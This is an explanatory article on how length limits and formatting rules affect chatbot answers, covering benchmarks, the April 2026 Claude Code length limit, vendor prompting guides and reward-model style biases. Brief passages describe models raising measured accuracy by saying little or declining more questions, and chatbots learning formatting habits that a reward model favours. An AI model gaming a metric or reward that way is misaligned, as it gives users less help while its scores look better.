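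Comparisons between models seem to favour long answers, but the models also differ in ability. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal questions, found a correlation of about 0.7 between a model's average answer length and the share of questions on which it met every marking criterion. Yet GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. The experts' answers averaged 536 words, and most of the models' extra text was headings, background and explanations of undisputed legal points. Still, choosing the model that writes the least is a poor way to get accurate short answers. In *HalluScore*, whose questions are in Arabic, OpenAI's o3 wrote the shortest answers of the four models compared on length, at about five words, and more than 80% of its answers contained factual hallucinations. Claude Opus averaged nearly 25 words and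 had a low rate of factual hallucinations, although its answers were more often partly wrong.

### How much text can go before content does

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a typical answer a reader could do without. They put factual questions from five datasets to 12 models, and two of the researchers labelled the parts of 500 responses by hand. The core answer made up about 42% of the text. Additional helpful information took up 21%, irrelevant material 18%, explanations 11.5% and pleasantries such as "I hope that helps!" 5%. The rest was repetition.

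By that count, about a quarter of the text could go without any loss of content. The cuts that prompts produce are less tidy. Poddar and colleagues added short instructions to the questions and compared the results with reference answers, using a score based on the words that two texts share in the same order. Recall here is the share of the reference answer's words that the response reproduces, and precision is the share of the response's words that match the reference. These are averages over the ten open-weight models:

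| Instruction | Reduction in length | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.1% | 13.6% |
| "Answer briefly." | About 38% | 49.0% | 19.8% |
| "Only provide the minimal answer." | About 60% | 42.6% | 30.0% |

On average, the instruction "Answer briefly" removed more than a third of the text and about 6% of the matching content. Asking for the minimal answer removed 60% of the text and 18% of the matching content, so the further cuts lost much more matching content relative to the text removed. The losses varied widely between models. Gemma 2 9B lost a fifth of its matching content with "Answer briefly" and more than a third with the minimal answer, while Phi-3 small lost none with "Answer briefly".

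The scores probably understate what readers lose. The reference answers were short, averaging between 4 and 68 tokens depending on the dataset, so the score doesn't fall when an answer drops a useful warning that the reference lacks. Matching the reference's words also doesn't prove that an answer is right. For a question about how to play music from an iPhone on an LG television, Gemma's brief answer first told the user to turn on Miracast, which iPhones don't support. Its minimal answer correctly recommended AirPlay.

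Asking a model for a shorter response is better than cutting its response off at a fixed length. In about 19% of the labelled responses, the core answer wasn't at the beginning, usually because the model opened with a pleasantry or background. A hard cap could remove the answer from those responses.

Explanations are the hardest part to judge, because some models work out the answer by writing them. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study by the data company DatologyAI of small models that answer questions about images, separated general wordiness from step-by-step reasoning. General wordiness did not improve accuracy in any of eight groups of tasks. Step-by-step reasoning beat short answers in four of the eight groups for models with 2 billion parameters, but in only one for models with 4 billion. DatologyAI sells the data selection that made its own models concise,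 so it has an interest in this result. The result nevertheless agrees with that of Hakim's answer-only prompt, where removing the reasoning lowered accuracy.

### Why an error rate favours saying little

Suppose that each claim a chatbot makes is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with n claims contains no errors is 0.95ⁿ, and the expected number of true claims is 0.95 × n.

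| Claims in the answer | Chance that all are true | Expected true claims | Expected false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 77% | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 36% | 19 | 1 |

The 20-claim bot and the 5-claim bot are equally reliable per claim, and the longer answer gives the reader four times as much true information. But 64% of the 20-claim bot's answers contain an error, compared with 23% of the 5-claim bot's, so an operator who counts answers with errors will conclude that the longer-answering bot is almost three times as bad.

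Real claims aren't fully independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography it writes will be wrong. But Zhao and colleagues found only a weak correlation, of about 0.1, between an error in one claim and an error in the next, and no detectable correlation with later claims. The simple calculation is therefore a reasonable guide for answers of that kind.

Counting errors per claim adjusts for length, but it still rewards saying little, because a model that puts its surest facts first can improve its percentage by stopping early. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found an extreme case when they retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five methods meant to make it more truthful. After one method, FAITH, trained it on short quiz answers, the model answered almost everything in a word or so. When asked for biographies,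 this version had the highest precision, 37.4% against 35.1% for the original model, but it averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12 for the original.

How empty answers are scored can decide which model looks best. On a set of general instructions, most of FAITH's responses contained no checkable claims. Amatya and colleagues gave those responses a precision of zero, which left FAITH with an average of 10.1%. Leaving them out would have raised it to 78.1%, well above the original model's 61.8%. A model's measured accuracy can also rise when it declines more questions. After training with another method, FLAME, the model declined 85% of a set of hard factual questions, up from 81%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but it answered no more questions correctly than before.

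These nearly empty answers score low on the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which the gov.uk benchmark also uses. When Amatya and colleagues counted only relevant claims, FAITH's biographies scored 0.036 and the original model's scored 0.325.

Longer answers don't necessarily score much higher on recall, however. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) collected the facts that a good answer should include and checked how many of them each model covered. On one set of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and covered 44.4% of the facts, while GPT-4o mini made about 38 claims and covered 42.6%. Gemini's precision was 10 points lower than GPT-4o mini's. The paper also weights each fact by its importance, since leaving out a person's middle name matters less than leaving out why they are famous.

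How long an answer should be depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a true claim has a benefit of 1 and a false claim does harm h, the 20-claim answer is worth 19 − h and the 5-claim answer 4.75 − 0.25h. These are equal when h is 19, so the longer answer is better unless one false claim does more harm than 19 true ones do good. The longer list is better for things to see in Lisbon, because one wrong opening time spoils at most an afternoon, but the shorter list is better for wild mushrooms that are safe to eat. With a list of medicines to avoid alongside a blood thinner, omissions are dangerous too, so a shorter list may have fewer errors and still put more patients at risk.

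## How to word a length limit

A poorly worded length limit can damage more than the style of a chatbot's answers. In April 2026, Anthropic added a two-sentence length limit to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, and the agent got worse at programming.

### The Claude Code length limit

Claude Code works through a programming task in a series of tool calls, such as opening a file, editing it or running tests. Between calls the model can write a few words about what it has found, and at the end it writes a final response. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, tended to write more than the model before it. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the extra writing made it "smarter on hard problems" but used more output tokens.

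Anthropic tried to reduce the wordiness through training, changes to how the product displays the model's thinking, and the prompt. One line added to the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and continued, "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail." Anthropic tested the change for several weeks, saw no loss on the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7.

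The limit lasted four days. While investigating complaints about quality, Anthropic ran ablations on a wider set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

Most of the complaints had other causes. Users had been reporting problems since early March, and Anthropic traced them to three separate changes:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
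|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| The length limit | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Only the first two of the three changes overlapped, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes all three as overlapping. Anthropic added the length limit six days after fixing the second fault, so nothing users noticed in March is evidence against the limit.

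Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation that showed the 3% drop or say whether it means percentage points, so an agent that had completed 700 of 1,000 tasks could complete either 21 or 30 fewer. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the other evaluations showed no change. One bad result among many can be due to chance, although a drop in two models makes that less likely.

Anthropic blames the limit "in combination with other prompt changes", which it doesn't describe. An ablation measures the effect of one line with the rest of the prompt in place, so the same limit might do more or less harm in a different prompt.

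Adding "unless more is needed" to a word limit doesn't make it safe. The 100-word limit on final responses had an exception for tasks that require more detail, and the harm happened anyway. This may be because the exception didn't cover the 25-word limit on text between tool calls. If the harm came from the final responses instead, the model must have applied the 100-word limit to tasks that needed more detail, perhaps because the figure set a norm for length. Anthropic hasn't published separate results for the two limits.

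Anthropic wrote the limit to address Opus 4.7's wordiness but also applied it to two older models. It has since told its developers to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for.

### Why a limit on visible text might harm the work

Anthropic hasn't explained how a rule about wording made the code worse, so every explanation is conjecture.

The text between tool calls may serve as working notes, because a model rereads its earlier remarks at each step. If it writes "the tests fail only on Windows, because of how this file builds paths", that remark can steer an edit ten steps later. Twenty-five words leave room for one such remark but not for three. The bug in the table lends this some support, since Claude became forgetful and repetitive when it lost its earlier reasoning. But the length limit didn't delete any reasoning, so the model still had a record of why it had done things.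 Shortening the notes would therefore do this kind of harm only if they contained something that the reasoning lacked.

Another possibility is that the model skips checks. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who thinks that an instruction to be "short and concise" stops the model from rereading its source material, and that a rule against describing its deliberations removes the step where it would have noticed a mismatch. The user wrote a script that runs before every file edit to counter these habits, and reported better results. The user also found brevity instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The better results do not establish that the length limit was at fault, although InfoQ treats them as confirmation. The script tackled five problems at once, and making a model reread its sources would probably help under any prompt.

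The model may also treat a request for a short report as a sign that the job is small, just as a contractor asked for a one-line update might assume that the client doesn't want a full survey. This resembles the idea that "briefly" changes what kind of answer a chatbot infers the user wants. If this explanation is right, a prompt can fix the problem by separating the work from the report, for example with "Check everything the task needs, then report the result briefly." Nobody appears to have tested that wording on the April prompt.

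In some tasks, limiting the report may make it less complete without harming the work itself. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes this in code review. When told to report only severe problems, Opus 5 may follow the instruction literally and report less. Anthropic advises asking for every problem and filtering the list in a second pass. A 100-word limit could have a similar effect on a review that found nine bugs, because a bug left out for lack of space looks the same to the reader as a bug the model missed. Omissions from the report can't explain lower scores on tasks graded only by running the finished code.

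### Reasoning effort and visible length

Of the three changes at Claude Code, one concerned the text users see and two concerned reasoning, which is mostly hidden from them. Operators can easily confuse text with reasoning because both use output tokens. Someone who wants shorter answers may turn down the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before and while it answers.

Lowering the effort setting doesn't work well as a way to shorten Claude Opus 5's answers, which are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models. Anthropic says the setting "controls how much the model thinks rather than how much it says", so an operator who lowers it may get long answers with less thought behind them. Anthropic advises asking for shorter answers in the prompt instead. Its *Prompting best practices*, which also covers newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, repeats the warning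 about Opus 5.

Lower effort is still a good way to save money and time if the quality holds, and Anthropic recommends using the low and medium settings freely on Opus 5 to do so. But the March change to Claude Code shows the risk. In Anthropic's tests, the model was only slightly less intelligent at medium effort than at high effort, and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that the product felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after five weeks.

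With reasoning turned off altogether, Opus 5 sometimes writes a tool call into the text the user sees, and the call never runs. It can also leak internal tags into its answer. A system prompt rule against thinking makes these leaks more common, so an operator who writes "don't think out loud" to shorten the answers may get stray markup in them. Anthropic reports that for most tasks, low-effort reasoning performs better than no reasoning at a similar cost.

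OpenAI's models have a separate verbosity setting for visible length, which can be low, medium (the default) or high. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends using this setting for the usual level of detail and the prompt for anything a particular task requires. Reasoning effort is a different setting, with six levels from "none" to "max".

| Control | What it changes | What it doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
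| Effort (Anthropic and OpenAI) | How much the model reasons | A shorter visible answer |
| Verbosity (OpenAI) | How much detail the answer contains | A particular length |
| Token cap (Anthropic and OpenAI) | The most tokens a response can use | A finished answer |

OpenAI says in a help article on response length that the verbosity setting "influences detail level but not hard limits". OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* calls the setting a hint, and suggests high verbosity for teaching, audits and handing work over to someone else. It advises developers to keep the prompt stable and change the setting. An operator whose users can choose between short and detailed answers can therefore use one prompt for both groups.

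The verbosity setting can also change the code a model writes. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, low verbosity produces shorter code with very few comments, while medium and high produce longer, more structured code with explanations in it. A programmer who chose "low" to avoid chatty replies might still want comments in the code.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* doesn't discuss verbosity, though it says GPT-6 supports the capabilities of GPT-5.6. For length and style, it offers wording that asks for "clear, concise paragraphs" that state the main point early and then give the detail the reader needs. So although OpenAI has a dedicated setting and Anthropic relies on the prompt, both now give developers wording to copy. Neither the GPT-5.6 guide nor the Opus 5 guide gives figures on how shorter answers affect accuracy.

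### A number, a general request or a rule of selection

A length limit can be a specific number, a general request for brevity, or an instruction about what to leave out. Anthropic and OpenAI have recommended versions of all three.

A numerical limit is the easiest to check. An OpenAI article gives "Write a 50-word summary" as an example. Another of its examples tells the model what to do if the limit is too low: "No more than 100 tokens. If you need more, say 'Need more room.'" That reply would baffle a customer, but a program could detect it and repeat the request with a higher limit. The article also suggests asking for an exact number of items, as in "List exactly five options." If only three options are any good, the model has to invent two more, which "up to five" avoids.

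A fixed word limit doesn't suit every question. A hundred words is far too many for a shop's opening hours and too few for what to do after a bank card is stolen. A number works best when it describes a real constraint, such as the size of a text message, and the operator should then explain that constraint. Anthropic recommends giving reasons for rules in general, and compares a bare ban on ellipses with one that explains that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A model told "Replies go out as text messages, so keep them under 160 characters" can infer that it should also leave out long web addresses and tables.

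A general request is shorter and more flexible. For conversational products, Anthropic suggests a few sentences that begin "Keep responses focused, brief, and concise" and then ask for short caveats and, unless the user wants more, a high-level summary. In a long system prompt, it recommends adding the reminder "Keep outputs reasonably concise" near the end. Anthropic reports that a short instruction of this kind makes Opus 5's answers shorter.

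The request for short caveats doesn't suit every product, because a caveat such as the student visa's ban on self-employment may matter more than the rest of the answer. A bot that gives legal, medical or financial information needs an instruction to keep caveats that affect what the user should do.

General requests for brevity also affect models differently. Opus 5 writes longer answers than its predecessors, so such a request counters that tendency. GPT-5.6 tends to be more concise than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI warns that "Be concise" or "Keep it short" can make its answers too brief. Months earlier, in December 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* had stated that GPT-5.2 benefited from explicit limits on verbosity. GPT-6 Astra, which came after GPT-5.6, tends towards detailed answers again. An operator who uses the same prompt for each model could therefore get answers that are too long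 from some and too short from others.

A selection rule helps the model decide what to include. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, from Anthropic, has one for reports at the end of a task. The first sentence should give the outcome, which is what the user would want if they asked only for the short version. Details and reasoning follow, and the model should "drop details that don't change what the reader would do next". OpenAI's similar rule for GPT-5.6 also lists what to keep: the conclusion, the evidence for it, any important caveat and the next action. The model should first cut introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background.

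OpenAI's list is safer for most chatbots because it explicitly protects caveats. Anthropic's version keeps a caveat only if the model correctly predicts that it would change what the reader does. That test is reasonable for a programmer's assistant, whose user is usually about to do something, but it suits a homework tutor less well. A student who asks why the sky is blue has no action to take, so a model that followed the rule strictly would cut the explanation the student came for. A tutor's rule could instead keep whatever the student needs to explain the answer to someone else.

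A selection rule also has a weakness, because unlike a numeric limit it doesn't cap the length of an answer. If nine things would change what the reader does, the answer will include all nine. Where the channel has a fixed size, an operator can combine the two and use the selection rule to determine what to cut first when space runs out.

For an ordinary support bot, a rule along these lines would draw on both companies' advice:

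> Answer the question in the first sentence. Then give the next step and any condition, exception or deadline that could change what the user does. If the question assumes something untrue, correct it. Leave out background, repetition and closing pleasantries. Write in full sentences.

The line about untrue assumptions is there because of the Phare results. Operators should test whether it works on questions that contain errors.

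The rule should also specify which text it covers. Besides answers, an agent writes progress updates and sometimes whole documents, and Anthropic gives separate wording for each. For updates on Opus 5, it suggests one sentence before the first tool call, then a brief message only when the model finds something important or changes direction. For documents, it suggests matching the length to what the task needs, without filler sections or repeated summaries. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, by contrast, may write too few updates during long tasks. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends removing any instruction that restricts updates and then explicitly asking for them. A limit like the one in Claude Code would make such a model write even fewer.

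### Shortening one answer

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to find out why last night's backup failed and to fix it. The agent's report could look like any of these:

| Version | Words | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 114 | "I looked into last night's backup. First I checked the schedule, which was correct, and then the network connection, which was also working. I then read the log and found that the backup started at 2:00 and stopped at 2:14 because the disk was full. Disks often fill up when people keep old backups for a long time. I considered compressing the files, but this would save little space. I deleted the temporary files and ran the backup again, and it finished. However, the disk has room for only two more nights. You may want to delete backups from before June or buy a larger disk. Let me know if you have any questions!" |
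| Compressed | 16 | "Disk full → backup failed 2:14. Tmp cleared, rerun OK. 2 nights left. Prune pre-June or upsize." |
| Selected | 46 | "Last night's backup is now complete. It failed at first because the disk was full, so I deleted temporary files and ran it again. The disk has room for only two more nights. Before then, delete the backups from before June or buy a larger disk." |

The original has 82 words before the news that the backup finished. A 100-word limit wouldn't necessarily improve it, because the agent could meet the limit by cutting the closing line and the sentence about the next two nights. The report would then be 96 words long, but it would be missing its most urgent point.

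The compressed version keeps almost every useful fact, but the manager may not know what "Tmp" or "upsize" means, or whether "2 nights left" refers to the disk. Anthropic's suggested prompt for Fable 5 warns against this kind of writing. It tells the model to keep answers short by being selective, not by squeezing the text into fragments, abbreviations, arrows or jargon, and it adds, "If you have to choose between short and clear, choose clear." Anthropic includes the warning because, after a long task, Fable 5 can lapse into dense shorthand and refer to thinking that the user never saw. Terse notes are acceptable between tool calls, where the model is in effect talking to itself, but the final report is for someone who has read none of those notes.

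The selected version leaves out the checks that found nothing, the general remark about disks, the rejected idea and the pleasantry. It mentions the deleted temporary files, even though most managers won't care about them, because the agent can't be sure that nobody needed them and the deletion may be hard to undo. Following a rule of selection takes this sort of judgement, and a model that judges badly will produce a short, clear report that omits something important. If the manager had asked what the agent tried, the two checks would belong in the answer as well.

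### Anthropic's shorter prompt for newer models

Three months after the length limit failed, Anthropic removed many more rules. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026), Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team reported that the company had cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

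Shihipar's explanation is that the old prompt constrained the models too much, often with contradictory rules. A single request could contain "leave documentation as appropriate" from one source and "DO NOT add comments" from another. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it first had to think about how to reconcile the instructions.

One of the deleted rules limited Claude's code comments to one short line, with no comments by default. That was wrong for complicated code that needs a paragraph of explanation, and for users who like comments. Under the new prompt, Claude should write code that resembles the code around it and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom", so it should comment more in files that already have many comments. A chatbot could similarly match the length of its answer to the detail in the user's question, although a short question can need a long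 answer.

In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu says her team found instructions that were right about 90% of the time and misleading in the other 10%. Because the model receives the prompt with every request, she recommends softening an instruction until it is always true. By that standard, a fact such as "Text messages hold 160 characters" is better than "Keep answers under 100 words," which would sometimes be wrong for almost any general chatbot.

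Some of this new advice conflicts with Anthropic's other guidance. Shihipar writes that newer models no longer need repeated instructions, and OpenAI also recommends stating each rule once. The Opus 5 guide, however, suggests repeating the request for brevity near the end of a long prompt. An operator could start with a single request and add the reminder only if answers are still too long. Shihipar also found that examples of how to use tools restricted the newest models, while the Opus 5 guide recommends examples to set the style of progress updates. Both could be right if examples help when an operator wants a particular form but get in the way when the model has to find its own solution.

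OpenAI also reports that, in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests, leaner prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66%. It describes these figures as directional. The tests removed repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together, so they don't show what removing a length limit would do.

"No measurable loss" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic had also seen no loss before it released the April limit. Its later evaluations may be better, but when Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change was an improvement, Wu said it couldn't. The July tests were also about programming, so they can't show that a support bot would still give refund warnings after losing 80% of its instructions.

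A request for brevity is often still useful even on the newest models, as Anthropic's suggestions for Opus 5 show. Smaller and older models may need more. Wu told Willison that only Anthropic's most advanced models get the shorter Claude Code prompt, and that older ones still have the full version because they lack the judgement to fill in what the shorter one leaves out. An operator who runs a cheap model for simple questions and a stronger one for hard questions may therefore need two length rules. The cheap model might get a word count for each type of question, and the stronger one a sentence about what its readers need to know.

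## Restricting lists, headings and other formatting

Paragraphs require a model to connect its points with words such as "because" and "unless". If the model leaves those words out, as bullets allow, the reader has to guess how the points fit together.

### What a list shows and what it hides

Numbered steps help readers who have to look away to carry out each one. Someone resetting a router can find step 4 again at a glance, but would have to reread a paragraph to find their place. Tables help with comparisons. If three phone contracts differ in price, data and length, a table puts the three prices in one column.

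Text that the reader must copy exactly needs formatting most. Markdown lets a writer mark text as code, which an app then displays character for character. Without that mark, the app may treat part of the code as formatting. It would display `2*3*4` as "234" with an italic 3, because Markdown uses a pair of asterisks for italics. In the programming language Python, a line's indentation determines which block of code it belongs to, so an app that drops the leading spaces breaks the program.

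Lists are worse at showing how one point affects another. Suppose someone asks whether to warm one room for an evening with an electric heater or with gas central heating. A list might look like this:

> - Gas costs about a quarter as much as electricity per unit of energy.
> - An electric heater warms only the room it is in.
> - Central heating warms every room where the radiator is on.
> - Radiator valves can turn off rooms you aren't using.

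The same facts in prose might read:

> The central heating is the better choice if you can turn off the radiators in the other rooms, because gas costs about a quarter as much as electricity. If you can't, the boiler has to warm the whole home, so an electric heater is probably cheaper.

All four bullets are true, but they don't answer the question. The first favours gas, the second favours the heater, and the reader has to work out that the answer depends on the radiator valves. The prose version explains this, but it risks an error by adding the claim that "an electric heater is probably cheaper", which would be wrong in a two-room flat with gas at a quarter of the price. The prose is also harder to search, which hardly matters with four facts but would with 15.

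Bullets take nothing away from items that stand alone, such as things to pack for a trip, but they weaken advice and explanations the most. An operator can compromise by allowing bullets but requiring each one to be long enough to include a reason. Anthropic did this in its 2025 prompts for Claude, which required each bullet to be at least one or two sentences long.

### Claude's list rules

Anthropic spent more than a year trying to get Claude to use fewer lists. By May 2025, the system prompt for Claude 4 already ruled out bullets in reports, documents and explanations unless the user asked for a list or ranking (Willison, 2025, *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*). Willison reads system prompts as a record of what models did before they were told not to, and takes the repeated rules against lists as a hint that language models "love to answer with lists".

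A year later, the ban was still in place. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian version of a page that reproduces the English prompt of 9 June, requires prose "without bullets, numbered lists, or excessive bolding" for reports and explanations. Another paragraph of the same prompt allows lists when the content is so multifaceted that they are essential for clarity. If a user wants a 12-step visa application explained but doesn't ask for a list, the second rule permits the numbered steps that the first forbids.

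In the prompt for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic dropped the ban:

| Situation | Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and explanations | No bullets or numbered lists unless the user asks | Lists if the user asks or if they help with clarity |
| The user asks for no formatting | No specific rule | Always comply |
| Friendly, personal or emotional chat | Prose in ordinary conversation unless the user asks for a list | No formatting |
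| Declining a task | No bullets | No bullets |
| Length of a bullet | At least one or two sentences, unless the user wants otherwise | No rule |

The promise to honour requests for plain text revived an earlier one in Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, but the reason for avoiding formatting in personal chats was new. According to the Fable 5.1 prompt, any formatting makes a conversation more formal and professional, which can feel out of place when someone is being friendly or is upset. A model given this reason could also leave formatting out of a toast for a friend's wedding.

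The change pleased at least one critic. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers because "they write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", meaning that they pack curt points into dense paragraphs. Breunig doesn't support this judgement with a sample of answers.

Breunig partly blames the system prompt, which discouraged bullets without explaining why. That could be true of Fable 5, but it doesn't fit Opus 5. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces three versions of that model's prompt, and even the first, from 24 July, has only a line permitting lists when the user asks or when they help with clarity. If Opus 5 had the same habit, it probably came from training or from instructions that Anthropic hasn't published. Willison notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want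 to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that the published prompt leaves out blocks of instructions for tools and other features.

Anthropic seems to have wanted plainer paragraphs from Opus 5. The versions of 30 October and 9 November include a preference for "short, direct sentences over compressed or clever phrasing".

Whatever the cause, an operator who bans bullets could get the result Breunig describes. The heating answer might become "Gas is a quarter of the price. Heater: one room only. Check the valves." This is the same list without the bullets, and it is harder to read. A better rule would be "Write in paragraphs, and explain how each point affects the answer," because it requires the explanation that the bullets left out.

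### Does a required format make answers less accurate?

Most experiments on this question test formats meant for software. JSON, the most common, puts each part of an answer in a named field, so a program can find the field called "answer" and read the number in it. XML and YAML do much the same with different punctuation.

The debate took off with Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, who tested several of the smaller models of the time. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, they compared ordinary text, a bare request for JSON, and a request for JSON with specified fields for the reasoning and the answer:

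| Model | Text | JSON | JSON with specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Asking for JSON without specifying the fields barely lowered the scores of three of the four models. Most of the drop came when the prompt also specified the fields, although malformed output may account for much of Claude 3 Haiku's steep decline. Tam and colleagues report that 60% of that model's JSON answers on this test contained errors that stopped software from reading them. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never made such errors, but its score still fell by 27 points.

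The order of the fields can also matter. Tam and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of several words, using a setting that forces the model to produce valid JSON. Every response put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Hakim's answer-only prompt caused a similar problem. However, a strict format helped on some tasks where the model only had to choose from a fixed set of options. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at picking one of 49 diagnoses.

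Later studies found smaller effects, or effects only in some models. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, describes a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models and included Markdown, which brings their work closest to an operator's problem. They compared each format with answers written under no format requirement, on competition maths, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. These are the average changes for the six open-weight models when the prompt requested a format but no software enforced it:

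| Requested format | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| JSON | −5.1 points |
| LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific documents | −4.7 points |
| XML | −4.2 points |
| Markdown | −2.9 points |

Average scores rose by 1.2 to 2.5 points for three of the four commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano). The average for the older GPT-5 nano fell by 5.2 points.

Fan argues that a format does harm when the task already stretches the model. The evidence comes mainly from 100 of the hardest problems in a set of competition maths. A long JSON prompt asked for the known values, the approach and a check of every step. To separate the format from the extra demands, Fan also wrote a long prompt that asked for the same parts in ordinary text:

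| Model | Short prompt, text | Long prompt, text | Long prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The middle column shows that asking for a fixed set of parts, without any special format, lowered the two weaker models' scores by 8 or 9 points. A rule such as "Always give a summary, the background, three options and a recommendation" might therefore lower accuracy on hard questions, even if the answer is in plain prose rather than JSON.

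Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's test but gained about one point in Lee and colleagues' test of maths with JSON. Fan's test used harder problems and required more elaborate fields. Fan also attributes much of the drop to responses cut off by the token cap, which an operator can fix by raising the cap. The cap doesn't explain the result for GPT-4o mini, which lost 28 points even when Fan quadrupled the cap and no response hit it.

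Spare capacity isn't a complete explanation either. Sonnet and Haiku solved almost the same share of the problems with the short prompt, so an operator couldn't have predicted from that score which model's accuracy would drop. Stronger models may also lose some accuracy. On problems from AIME, a harder maths competition, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% under JSON, but the difference was only seven problems out of 133.

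In both studies, the remedy was to let the model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards. When Fan did this within a single response, Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% without JSON. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by sending a second request to reformat the answer, or by turning on reasoning. The Grok reply bot works similarly, since it starts from an existing analysis. The worst choice is to leave the model no room to reason before answering. When Fan made GPT-4o mini submit its answer through a tool call, it filled in the fields immediately and solved 10% of the problems instead of 60%.

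These experiments tested adding a format to otherwise unrestricted answers, not banning lists or bold type. A reasonable guess is that requiring plain prose barely reduces accuracy in a model that reasons first, because it formats its answer after solving the problem. The risk is greater with a small model that does its arithmetic in numbered lines, especially if the rule limits it to one paragraph.

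Lee and colleagues found that a format can damage the writing itself. Asking Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, for LaTeX lowered its quality score by 6.8 points from 56.7. Removing the markup before an AI judge scored the text didn't help, so the symbols alone didn't explain the drop. When the model wrote freely first and converted the text afterwards, its score fell by only half a point.

### How ratings encourage formatting

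Chatbots' heavy use of bullets and bold type probably comes partly from training on people's ratings. A developer shows raters two answers to the same question and records which one they prefer. It then trains a reward model to predict those choices, and trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters choose answers with bold type slightly more often, the reward model may score such answers higher. The chatbot can then learn to use bold type everywhere, even where no rater would have wanted it.

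*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) examined several large collections of choices between pairs of answers and found that people and GPT-4 both preferred longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. Open-source reward models had similar biases. One of the collections, with 700,000 pairs of answers, had already been used to train a series of strong reward models, so a bias in it could spread to many chatbots. A preference for lists isn't always a mistake, though, because some questions call for a list and a careful answer may be more likely to include one.

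An individual's *chatbot arena analysis* used 11 style features, such as word count, headings, bullets and flattery, to predict the winner in about 98,000 votes on LM Arena, the voting site now called Arena, without considering the answers' meaning. The AUC was 0.656, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Style clearly matters, but it leaves most of the outcome unexplained, and formatting is only one part of style.

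In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that created the site, introduced a correction called style control. Its ranking method gives each model a strength, β, and estimates the chance that model A beats model B from the difference between their strengths. Style control adds a term for the difference in style. For length alone, the formula is:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The style difference z is A's length minus B's, divided by their combined length, and γ measures how much voters favor longer answers. If A writes 300 tokens and B writes 100, z is 0.5. If γ is 0.3, A would then have a 54% chance of beating an equally strong B, instead of 50%. The method attributes the extra 4 points to length and leaves A's strength unchanged. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold type and lists.

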